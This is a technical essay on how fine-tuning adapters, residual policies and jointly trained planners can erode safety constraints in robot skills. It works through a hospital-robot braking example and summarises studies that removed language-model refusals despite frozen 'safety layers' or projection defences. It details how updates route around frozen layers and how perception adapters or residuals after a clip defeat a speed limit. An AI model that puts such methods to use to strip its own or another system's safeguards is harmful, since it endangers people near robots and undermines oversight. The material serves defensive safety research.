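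Combined adapters can reach the maximum rank, which is the sum of their individual ranks. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) combined eight rank-16 adapters for an image-recognition model, and in most cases the result had an average rank of exactly 128. One merging method trimmed the updates before combining them, which destroyed their low-rank structure and gave an average rank of 766 out of a possible 768. The adapters were trained separately rather than successively, but the same bound applies to their sum.

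Successive rounds don't always raise the rank. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that their directions can overlap, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that *ReLoRA* doesn't guarantee a minimum rank.

But overlap doesn't protect a constraint. Suppose each of three rounds adds 0.3p to the speed of the one-layer "drive" skill. With a person beside the robot and a distant target, the speed rises from 0.1 metres per second to 0.4, then 0.7, then 1.0. The total change still has rank 1, but it removes the brake. If the rounds don't overlap, they can remove a more complicated constraint piece by piece. The first might cancel the brake and the second the swerve away from people, even though neither round could cancel both.

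Engineers can keep the total change within rank r by training a single adapter from the original weights at every update, much as the Oslo design does for each specialist. But even a rank-1 change is enough to remove the brake.

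## Does it matter where the adapter is placed?

Placement matters a great deal for an enforced constraint and much less for a learned one. A fixed speed cap holds against any adapter that acts before it, but fails if something adds to the speed afterwards or if training changes the sensor information the cap depends on. For a learned constraint, engineers could try to keep adapters out of the layers that seem to carry it. In language models, this has worked reliably only when the training data contained very few harmful examples.

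### Why an adapter can go around a frozen layer

Suppose "drive" has two layers. The first computes a braking signal, b = 0.9p, from the nearness p of a person, and the second computes speed = g − b. An engineer who traces the brake to the first layer might freeze it and allow an adapter only in the second. That adapter can learn to add b to the speed:

speed = g − b + b = g

The first layer still produces the same braking signal, but the robot no longer slows down. Freezing the second layer and putting the adapter in the first doesn't help, because the adapter can reduce b to zero before the second layer uses it.

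A trained network may not have such an easy way around its constraints. Experiments on refusal in language models are the best available test of this.

### Freezing the weights that matter most for safety

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the individual weights responsible for refusals in Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight by how much setting it to zero would disturb the model's refusals, then excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the model's weights made it answer over 90% of harmful requests, while it kept most of its general ability.

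Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the few weights that seem to carry refusal would protect it. They froze increasing shares of the most safety-critical weights in the 7-billion-weight model and trained the rest on ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model then failed to refuse.

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
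| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped noticeably only when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples. Fine-tuning on 50 examples removed most refusals even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

Freezing weights worked better in a later experiment. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model on an ordinary task and tested it with four kinds of harmful prompting. Its average harmfulness score was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.4 with 50% frozen. But they argue that freezing individual weights works poorly because safety is spread across combinations of weights.

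Suppose the hospital robot has two scanners that give the same reading p when someone is straight ahead, and "drive" puts a weight of −0.45 on each. If the engineer freezes one weight, training can raise the other to +0.45, which cancels the brake. If the engineer rewrites the layer in terms of the sum and difference of the readings, the whole brake for a person straight ahead depends on the weight on the sum, which the engineer can freeze. Kim and colleagues made a similar change of coordinates using the model's internal activity on harmful prompts and refusals. Freezing 10% of the rewritten weights brought the score down to 14.7, lower than the score from freezing 50% of the original weights.

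This only works if a constraint has directions that other skills don't share, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along supposed safety directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

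### The "safety layers" proposal

Freezing whole layers is simpler than picking out individual weights. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared how four chat models processed harmful and ordinary questions. In the first few layers, the models' internal activity was nearly the same for both. It began to diverge in a band of middle layers, which the researchers called the safety layers. In Llama 3 8B, these are layers 6 to 12 of 32, counting from 0.

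They then fine-tuned each model with its safety layers frozen. With ordinary training data, the share of harmful questions that Llama 3 answered rose from 5.8% to 9.6%, compared with 44.4% when all layers could change. Freezing the same proportion of individual safety-critical weights gave almost no protection, as the share still rose to 43.7%.

The protection weakened as the researchers added harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones:

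| Harmful examples added | Llama 2, all layers trained | Llama 2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, all layers trained | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

### What happens with a hundred harmful examples?

Jungseob Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing under harder conditions in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for six chat models from four families on up to 100 harmful requests and answers, with no ordinary data to dilute them.

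They first looked for the depth at which they could restore each model's refusal. They ran the original and the damaged model on the same text and copied the original's internal state at one layer into the damaged model. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying at layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5% of harmful requests, while copying at layer 15 restored it for 77–91%. The change was similarly abrupt in the other models, though at different depths.

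They then froze every layer up to about that depth and trained new adapters in the layers above. The table shows the range of results over three runs with 100 harmful examples. Llama Guard again judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal after, layers frozen | Harmful answers, nothing frozen | Harmful answers, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
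| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Refusal fell to nearly zero in all six models, as it did when nothing was frozen. The refusal figures somewhat overstate the harm, because they count as refusals only answers that contain a standard refusal phrase. With the layers frozen, 30% of answers contained no such phrase but were judged safe, up from 7% without freezing. Many of these repeated the request and added that it was illegal or unethical. Even so, most models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

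The adapters had removed refusal in a different way. In Llama, copying restored refusal at layer 15 when all layers could change. That depth stayed the same when layers 0 to 5 were frozen, but it moved to layer 27 or 28 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen, and to layer 29 or 30 when layers 0 to 23 were frozen. In the other five models, it moved to between two and nine layers above the frozen ones. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, the total size of the update fell to 55% of its original value, but the average change in each matrix still being trained grew by 57%.

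The frozen layers probably still carried information about which requests were harmful. In a related test without freezing, a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activity could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones after the attack. But a similar classifier worked almost as well on models that had never been trained to refuse. So a network can represent a danger without acting on it. In the same way, the frozen first layer of "drive" still computes b after the second layer has stopped using it.

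Lee and colleagues also retested the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published, using full fine-tuning, as in the original method, and 100 harmful examples. With those layers frozen, refusal ended between 0% and 19% across the four models, and freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere worked about as well. Lee and colleagues say the earlier evaluation used only ordinary data and data with hidden triggers, but it also included the harmful mixtures in the table above. In those mixtures, 100 harmful examples did much less damage, perhaps because they were combined with 1,000 ordinary examples. The two groups also used different training settings.

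### When does freezing layers help?

Freezing can work when there are only a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues compared freezing the lower layers with freezing the same number of upper layers, to check whether it mattered which layers were frozen or only how many.

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, lower layers frozen | Refusal, upper layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
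| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The adapter's location clearly mattered in Llama and OLMo, but hardly at all in Yi. In Llama, the protection held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25. The sixth model, OLMo 2 13B, couldn't be tested this way because fine-tuning on 5 or 10 examples didn't remove its refusal even with nothing frozen.

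The most practical result is that freezing Llama's lower layers helped preserve refusals when few of the training examples were harmful. With 5 harmful examples in 100, the partly frozen model kept a refusal rate of 74–92%, compared with 0–10% when nothing was frozen, and it learned the ordinary task nearly as well as the unfrozen model. With 15 harmful examples, its refusal rate fell to 8–14%. Freezing could therefore protect a robot from a few stray demonstrations of unsafe driving, but probably not from a reward for deliveries per hour, which favours going faster on every trip past a person.

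When all but the last one or two layers were frozen, training on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal rates to 13% or less in four of the models. The two OLMo models kept some of their refusal behavior. With two trainable layers, the 7-billion-weight version refused 33–50% of requests and the 13-billion-weight version refused 71–78%. With one trainable layer, they refused 66–73% and 90–96%, respectively. It is unclear why the OLMo models continued to refuse more often than the others.

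Another weakness of protecting only the middle of a model is that it leaves the bottom layers open. Adapters in just the bottom four layers cut refusal to between 0% and 32% in all six models, so any scheme that leaves those layers unprotected leaves a way to remove the constraint.

These experiments used written examples from a single collection of harmful data, and none involved a robot or a reward. A robot skill may also have far fewer layers than a language model. The networks that Lyngset and colleagues adapted have three hidden layers. With so few, fine-tuning would have fewer other layers to change to compensate for a frozen one, but an engineer could also freeze fewer layers before the skill became unable to learn.

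### Before or after the clip?

An enforced constraint has a known location, so engineers can choose whether to put an adapter before or after it. Suppose they add a fixed clip that limits the hospital robot's speed to 0.2 metres per second whenever a person is beside it. The frozen skill already slows to 0.1 metres per second then. The table shows what different adapters could do when a person is beside the robot and the target is far away.

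| Trained part | Speed from the skill | Speed after the clip | Speed at the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adapter in the skill, before the clip | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Residual of 0.5 added after the clip | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Adapter in perception that hides the person from both skill and clip | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same adapter, but the clip has its own sensor | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

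The adapter in the second row has removed the learned brake completely, and the robot passes people twice as fast as before. The clip still keeps the robot's speed from exceeding 0.2, whatever the adapter's rank or training reward. However, the clip limits only speed, so it wouldn't stop an adapter from making the robot steer closer to people.

Training with the clip in place also does not reward the skill for recovering its own brake. If the reward depends only on how the robot actually moves, outputs of 0.3 and 3 metres per second receive the same reward when the clip reduces both to 0.2. As Zhou and colleagues warn, the clip could then hide an unsafe skill until someone removed the clip.

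*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) formally defines a safety filter as a final step that every action passes through before the robot carries it out. Daneshmand and colleagues also put their override last, after the LoRA adapters.

Engineers could place an adapter on the wrong side of the clip without noticing. A supplier might deliver "drive" as a sealed unit with the clip inside. LoRA would need access to the skill's layers, but a residual policy needs only the skill's output, so an engineer could easily add one outside the unit. The residual would then act after the clip, even though nobody had altered the clip.

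Clipping the commands again after the addition solves this. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand's frozen policy produces commands clipped to between −1 and 1. A trained residual then adjusts them, and a final clip keeps the result within the same bounds however large the residual is. Those bounds are only a general range for the commands, so the hospital robot's final clip would have to apply the lower limit when people are near.

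The last element must also stay fixed. The safety filter in *FAITH* (2026) uses a trained network to correct unsafe actions, then clips the result to an allowed range. The clip guarantees the range, but the network can still misjudge which actions are safe because of learning errors. If engineers later added an adapter to that network and trained it on the task, the network's corrections would no longer be an enforced constraint.

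A planner adapter acts even earlier. It can change which skill runs and what target that skill receives, but it can't raise the speed above 0.2 if every skill's commands pass through the same clip. If only "drive" has the clip, the planner could learn to call a skill without one.

### Adapters in perception

A speed clip that depends on whether someone is nearby needs that information from a sensor, often through a neural network. If the network misses a person in the corridor, the clip allows the robot to travel at full speed, as its rule specifies. An adapter in the perception network can therefore defeat the constraint without changing it. It can also defeat a learned constraint, because the frozen skill's behavior depends on the input it receives.

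The best evidence that such adapters have wider effects comes from *VLA-Retain* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which put rank-32 LoRA adapters only in the visual part of five vision-language-action models and froze everything after it. One set of adapters learned to cope with a moved camera and another with noisy images. Each model was tested on the same 10,030 simulated episodes before and after training. The episodes also varied the lighting, background, instructions, object layout and starting position of the robot. The table shows the results of training for a moved camera. Its last two columns give the changes, in percentage points, across the six conditions that the training didn't target.

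| Model | Success with moved camera, before | After | Average change elsewhere | Worst change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2% | 94.5% | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| π0.5 | 70.7% | 92.7% | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8% | 83.4% | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0% | 34.7% | −10.1 | −17.8 |
| X-VLA | 19.6% | 89.0% | −4.6 | −10.7 |

Across both kinds of training, average success in other conditions fell in 8 of 10 cases. Success with reworded instructions fell in 9 of the 10, even though the adapters were only in the visual part of the model. General forgetting doesn't fully explain the losses, since nearly all the models did almost as well as before on the original, unvaried tasks. Training on a wider range of conditions raised overall success, but every model still got worse in at least one condition.

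The losses were mostly modest, and Xu and colleagues measured task completion rather than safety. But an engineer who adapted the hospital robot to a new camera and tested it only with that camera could miss a similar loss in how well it detects people in dim light.

Two less direct results suggest how detection might fail. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that robot models lose visual knowledge of subjects missing from their robot training data. People could be one of those subjects if nobody appears in the training scenes. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) also finds that training only on robot data degrades a model's visual representations, and proposes keeping part of the visual network frozen.

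In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA for a UR5 robot arm. The fine-tuned model reached 100% accuracy on its training data, but tests, including one with a black image, showed that its actions depended only weakly on the camera image. Its outputs also differed markedly from the original model's on examples the original had passed. A robot whose actions hardly depend on the camera image won't slow down for a person in view, even if its visual network still detects people well.

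### Adapters in the skill and its output

An adapter can be placed in the body of a skill or in its output layer, which produces the motor commands. If the final command is clipped, an adapter in either place can't exceed that limit, because the clip is applied afterward. But it can cancel a learned brake. Restricting adapters to the output layer offers little protection, because a rank-1 change there was enough to remove the brake in the one-layer example.

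It may also make the skill learn less well, as it did for Daneshmand and colleagues with their four-legged robot. The loss is larger in large robot models. When Ferchau and colleagues adapted π0 to their robot arm with the visual encoder frozen, the arm completed an average of 14% of each assembly task, compared with 74% when the encoder was fully trained. Freezing the whole vision-language part and training only the part that produces movements gave 15%. A model already suited to its robot's hardware might need less visual retraining, but here freezing perception to protect a constraint would have left the arm unable to do most of each task.

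Engineers can avoid most of this trade-off for an enforced constraint by giving the clip its own sensor and fixed processing. The hospital robot's laser scanner could measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and lower the speed cap without using the camera network. The scanner might slow the robot for a trolley as well as a person, and it could still miss someone. But engineers could then put adapters anywhere before the clip, including in the camera network, without changing the information the clip uses.

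## What changes when the planner learns at the same time?

A learning planner determines which situations the skills are used in, and those situations become the skills' training data. If driving past people earns more reward, the planner can speed up the loss of a skill's braking constraint. It can also learn to avoid people, which leaves the constraint mostly intact. Adapters don't stop this erosion, but they make it easier to find and undo than joint training does, as long as each skill has its own adapter and nobody merges it into the frozen weights.

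### Frozen skills can still break a limit

When skills are frozen, training changes only which skill runs and what inputs it gets. This arrangement is still common. In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026), for example, a high-level controller learns from rare task rewards to pick a new skill every few steps, while the skills stay fixed. No skill can lose its constraint this way, but the robot can still go too fast.

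The one-layer "drive" skill computes speed = g − 0.9p. In its original training, the goal drive g never exceeded 1, so the robot passed people at no more than 0.1 metres per second. If nothing caps g, and the planner learns to set a target farther away than any used in training, g could rise to 2. The robot would then pass the next person at 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 metres per second. The skill's weights haven't changed, but the 0.9p term that slows the robot near people is too small to offset the larger g.

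Engineers could cap g at 1. That works for this skill, but capping inputs doesn't always limit a frozen skill to familiar behaviour. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) used a frozen humanoid robot controller that takes a command of 256 numbers. They searched in simulation for commands that would produce new physical effects, and rescaled every command to the fixed length the controller expects. The controller's original training had included no interaction with objects, yet the robot climbed over a hurdle, lifted a shutter and walked under it, and opened a door while carrying a cube. Researchers ran this search deliberately, but a planner in training looks for inputs that earn reward, so it could also find behaviour that nobody has tested.

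The frozen controller still restricted the robot somewhat. When the group searched over corrections added directly to the joint commands, much as a residual policy does, the robot in the best run got past the shutter by crawling on its torso.

A planner can also use sound skills unsafely. In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra write programs that called a frozen robot model and simple arm movements. The prompt included an instruction not to touch an obstacle. The system completed 50.0% of the tasks and left the obstacle in place in 34.4% of runs. These figures rose to 81.2% and 91.9% when the system checked each route outside the language model and chose grasps that kept clear of the obstacle. The experiment shows that unchanged skills are not enough to make a robot safe, but it doesn't test whether constraints erode, because these skills had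 no obstacle rule to lose and the planner wasn't training.

Engineers can narrow the planner's options by training the constraint into the skills first. *COLLIE* (2026) trains simulated robots' skills to avoid hazardous areas, then trains a controller to choose among those skills.

### How a planner and an adapter could erode a brake together

Once "drive" has an adapter, it can change while the planner is learning, and a change in either one affects which choices lead to higher reward for the other. Suppose the hospital robot has two routes to the pharmacy. The service corridor is 54 metres long and empty, so it takes 36 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. The lobby route is only 30 metres, but people stand close to the robot for half of it.

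| Speed near people | Lobby route | Service corridor | Faster route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s (original skill) | 40 s | 36 s | Corridor |
| 0.6 m/s | 35 s | 36 s | Lobby |
| 1.0 m/s | 25 s | 36 s | Lobby |
| 1.5 m/s (no brake) | 20 s | 36 s | Lobby |

At first the planner mostly chooses the corridor. It tries the lobby on perhaps one trip in ten, because learning by trial and error requires some exploration. On those trips "drive" explores too, and sometimes passes people a little faster than usual. The faster trips receive more reward, so the adapter's update raises the speed.

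At 0.6 metres per second, the lobby becomes the faster route. The planner switches to it for nine trips in ten, which gives the adapter nine times as much training at driving near people, all of it rewarding more speed. As the speed rises, the lobby route saves more time over the corridor, and the planner becomes even less likely to switch back.

If the skills had stayed frozen, the robot would have kept to the corridor, as in the first row of the table. An adapter with a fixed planner would still have weakened the brake, but only on one trip in ten.

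This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, because none of the systems described in this section measured a learned safety constraint while a planner and skill adapters trained together. The argument also depends on the building. If the corridor were 27 metres long, the robot would take 18 seconds to travel it, and the lobby route would be slower even without the brake. The planner would then learn to avoid people, and training would put less pressure on the brake than it would with a fixed planner that sent the robot through the lobby every day.

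Published systems contain separate parts of the loop. In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model planner and a small skill network together in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. In their analysis, the planner determines which states and goals the skills train on, and the skills determine which plans work best. Their LoRA adapter was in the planner, and all the skill network's weights could change, so the adapter did nothing to protect the skills. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the same mutual influence in simulated robots that learn to wrestle, fence and box. Better strategies put a robot in new situations that require new skills, and new skills make better strategies possible.

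Carta and colleagues also had to prevent a feedback loop in the opposite direction. If the planner never picks goals that the skills perform badly, the skills never practise those goals and never improve at them. Their system therefore gives every goal a small minimum chance of being offered. A hospital planner that avoids people could cause a similar problem, because "drive" would get no practice at braking while training in empty corridors kept changing its adapter.

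*Residual Skill Policies* (Rana, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest match to the adapter arrangement. The researchers froze skills learned from demonstrations, then trained a planner and a residual policy together on four simulated robot-arm tasks that the original controllers couldn't solve. Their method beat every alternative they tested. They note that the residual gives the agent full control over its individual actions, which is why it could solve the new tasks. This control also means that the frozen skills no longer limit what the agent can do.

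### Can training in turns break the loop?

The loop continues only while both parts keep responding to each other, so engineers could stop it by training them one at a time. Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) did this in *DecomposeR* with a language model that researches a question and writes a report. The planner and the writer each have a LoRA adapter. Both adapters first learn the basics from a stronger model's examples. The planner's adapter then trains on rewards that depend only on the plan, and stays fixed while the writer's adapter trains on its own rewards. One reason they give is that when two policies learn together, each acts as the other's environment, so neither has a stable problem to solve.

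In the hospital, the planner would learn with the original "drive" skill, settle on the corridor and keep choosing it while the adapter trained. Few trips would go near people, so the brake would weaken slowly. But if "drive" had reached 0.6 metres per second by then and the engineers trained the planner again, the planner would switch to the lobby. Alternating between planner and adapter training many times is a slower version of the same loop. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) uses the opposite order, training the executor before the planner, so the planner responds to whatever the first stage did to the skills.

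Separation may also reduce performance. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that a language agent did 5.63% worse when its planner and executor were separate modules than when one model learned both jobs. That comparison changed the agent's structure as well as the training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training them in turns.

### What joint training passes on to the skills

Some large robot models are still trained jointly. *CoT-WAM* (2026), for example, trains a planner and an action model together, linked by learned numbers instead of written instructions. Two older methods show more clearly what the skills learn from.

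In the 2019 method of Li and colleagues, the planner picks a skill, which runs for k steps. The skill's reward comes from the planner's **advantage**, which measures how much better those k steps turned out than the planner expected:

advantage = reward received + γ · V(end) − V(start)

V is the planner's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts future rewards. Each of the k steps receives 1/k of the advantage.

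Suppose the planner's estimate is 10 when the robot enters the lobby. Ten steps later the robot hasn't delivered anything, but it has got further than expected, and the estimate is 10.5. Ignoring the discount, the advantage is 0.5, so each of the ten steps earns 0.05. A robot that rushed past the visitors would have got further and earned more.

This reward replaces the one the skills would otherwise receive from the environment. If engineers first taught "drive" to brake by penalising closeness, that penalty disappears unless they also include it in the task reward. If they do, the method still divides it equally among the ten steps, so the step that took the robot too close to someone gets the same penalty as the other nine.

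Li and colleagues' method learned faster and ended higher on all three simulated tasks than a method that started from the same skills but kept them frozen. In a maze for a swimming robot, it reached almost 100% success in under 200 rounds of training. They also proved that improving the skills on this reward improves the task reward of the whole agent, provided that the two levels take turns learning and γ is close to 1. In practice, they updated both levels from the same data, which was about twice as fast as taking turns and ended at the same success rate. The proof covers only task reward, so removing a brake that delays deliveries counts as an improvement.

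They also warn that in some other forms of joint training, the planner's choices can lose their meaning and one skill can end up doing everything. If "dock" gradually took over the driving, a test of the brake in "drive" would miss the problem.

Skill-Critic, the 2024 method of Hao and colleagues, gives the original skills some protection. The skills come from demonstrations, and further training maximises

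reward − α · D(current skill, demonstrated skill)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two skills give every action the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The method automatically adjusts the weight α to keep the average divergence at a target the engineers choose.

In the racing game, Skill-Critic took 27.2 seconds, which was faster than both the frozen skills and Rana and colleagues' residual method, which took 29.9. The game's own expert driver took 26.1. The cars with updated skills also spent less time scraping the wall than the car with frozen skills, which couldn't plan a path at high speed. A car loses time when it hits a wall, so the reward here also favored safe driving.

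If the people who recorded the demonstrations slowed down near others, the penalty would help preserve that habit, but it limits only the average departure from the demonstrations. A robot that is near people in 5% of its steps can depart by 20 times the target in those steps, match the demonstrations everywhere else, and still meet the target. In one of the group's maze tests, a looser target led to more reward, so engineers who tune the method for performance will tend to loosen it.

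Neither group aimed to preserve a safety constraint or tested for one. But joint training can be combined with an enforced constraint. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025), both levels learn, but each skill chooses its actions by solving an optimisation problem with the safety limits as constraints.

### What separate adapters still offer

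Several 2026 systems keep a separate adapter for each job on one frozen model. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which came second in a household-robot contest, has four adapters, for picking, placing, opening and closing, and a router that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) has one adapter for planning and another for turning plans into code, and *From History to State* (2026) has one for each family of tasks. All of these adapters learned from recorded examples, not from reward while a planner was also learning. With a learning planner, the same design would still give engineers three advantages over joint training, even if a constraint erodes.

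An adapter makes the original skill easy to restore. If "drive" stops braking, the engineers can switch off its adapter, whereas after joint training they would need a saved copy. Li and colleagues' method keeps all the skills in one network, so restoring that copy would also undo every improvement to the other skills.

Switching off the adapter doesn't restore the planner, though. In the example above, the planner would keep choosing the lobby, where the robot would brake properly but take 40 seconds instead of 36 and pass far more people than it did originally. The planner might also have learned to pass inputs that the original skill never received, such as a g of 2. Restoring the planner's earlier weights at the same time is safer.

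Engineers can also check each skill's change separately by replaying the same recorded sensor readings with its adapter on and off. Any difference in speed must come from that adapter. When the skills share a network, comparing saved copies after joint training shows that the robot changed, but not which skill's training was responsible.

Finally, training one skill doesn't change the weights of the others. In Lyngset and colleagues' proposed library, an adapter for docking can't alter "drive". *ReinforceGen* (2025) separates its skills in a similar way, with one residual for each. Separation can also help learning. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a real robot with wheels and arms. A single residual for the whole robot raised average success on two tasks from 47.5% to 50.0%,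 while separate residuals for the wheels and the arm raised it to 85.0%. The separate residuals were not fully independent, because the arm's residual takes the wheels' correction as an input. Removing the wheels' residual would change the arm's output.

Merging can cancel all three advantages. Once engineers merge an adapter into a skill and discard A and B, they can no longer switch it off, and repeated merges make each change harder to separate from later ones. Merging into a base that several skills share is worse, because it changes all of them at once. It also makes later adapters depend on earlier ones. Hussain and colleagues merged the planner's adapter into the model before the writer's adapter began reinforcement learning. Removing the planner's change later would leave the writer's adapter on different weights from the ones it finished training on.

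Shared layers have a similar effect even without merging. If all the skills use one camera network, an adapter placed there to improve docking also changes the input to "drive", and the engineers can't remove it for one skill and keep it for the other.

Separate weights don't guarantee separate behaviour either, because each skill starts wherever the last one left the robot. Rho and colleagues found that running one skill could put a robot in a state from which the next skill did something quite different. They welcomed these combinations because they made a small set of skills more versatile. But if an adapter changed a hospital robot's "open a door" skill so that it ended with the robot already rolling, "drive" would start at a higher speed than it ever had in training. Although "drive" itself hadn't changed, it might then brake too late for someone behind the door.

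## Which further limits on an adapter protect a constraint?

Only limits that engineers can check against the robot's commands reliably protect a constraint. A fixed clip on the final command works with any adapter. A bound on how far an adapter can change a command works if the frozen skill stays far enough inside its limit. A certified range of weights also works, but so far only for small networks in small environments. Methods that steer an adapter away from directions linked to safety often help, but they guarantee much less.

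### Correcting the direction of an update

Language-model researchers have proposed several ways to correct a LoRA update, ΔW = BA, according to its direction. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, describe one that runs after training and needs no data. It needs two copies of the original model, one from before its developers trained it for safety and one from after. For each layer, it works as follows:

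1. Subtract the earlier weights from the later ones to get V, the change that safety training made.
2. Build the projection matrix C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying an update by C keeps the part that moves the layer's output in directions that V also moves it, and deletes the rest.
3. Compare CΔW with ΔW. A similarity of 1 means that they point the same way.
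4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, keep ΔW.

The method rests on the hypothesis that updates become harmful when they point away from V. To test it, Hsu and colleagues trained two chat models on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model didn't refuse and a score for its summaries.

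| Model and measure | Original | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, not refused | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 34.0% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, not refused | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries | 28.7% | 49.4% | 49.0% |

Safe LoRA's correction restored most of the lost refusals and lowered the score on the new summarization task by less than a point. It replaced the update in only about 11% of Llama 2's adapted layers and 35% of Llama 3's. Correcting more layers generally made the summaries worse. Safe LoRA also worked on a Llama 2 model trained on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, cutting the share of requests the model didn't refuse from 86.7% to 6.7%.

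In the one-layer "drive" skill, C can keep a harmful adapter and delete a useful one. Suppose an early version had no brake and later training added the brake's weight of −0.9. V is then zero except for that −0.9, which affects only the speed, so C keeps every change to the speed and deletes every change to the turning. (VᵀV has no inverse here, so C uses the pseudoinverse, the standard substitute.) The adapter that cancels the brake changes only the speed, so C leaves it unchanged, with a similarity of 1. C would delete an adapter that only improved the steering.

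This also holds beyond small examples, because the update that exactly undoes safety training is −V, and the projection leaves −V unchanged in any layer (C(−V) = −V). The projection therefore can't rule out the worst update. It helps only when training finds a different one, which seems to happen often in language models.

### Protecting directions instead of keeping them

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the opposite of Safe LoRA, deleting the part of an update that lies in directions linked to safety instead of keeping it. Li and colleagues run the model on about 300 harmful requests paired with safe answers and find the strongest directions, U, in each layer's output. They then place a fixed matrix, I − UUᵀ, after the adapter, which removes whatever the adapter adds along U throughout training. The method doesn't need a copy of the model from before safety training, so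 it suits a robot skill that learned to drive and brake at the same time.

If U is the speed output of "drive", the adapter can't change the speed. This preserves the brake, but the robot can't learn to drive faster in empty corridors or slower on bends. A hidden layer with 400 outputs leaves more room for learning, but also more ways around the protection, because a later layer can turn the unprotected outputs into speed.

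**Null-space methods** protect inputs instead. They allow only updates for which ΔWx = 0 for every protected input x, so the layer's output for those inputs can't change. If every adapted layer follows this rule for the inputs it receives, the network's output stays the same in the protected situations. But each linearly independent protected input leaves the adapter one less direction to learn from. "Drive" has only three inputs, so protecting it for a person beside the robot on a straight path, on a bend and close to the target uses up all three directions, and the adapter can't learn anything.

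An engineer might protect only the nearness direction, p, to leave room for learning. Training then can't alter the brake weight of −0.9, but it can raise the weight on the goal drive, g, from 1 to 1.2. The robot would then pass people at 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 metres per second, above the 0.2 limit.

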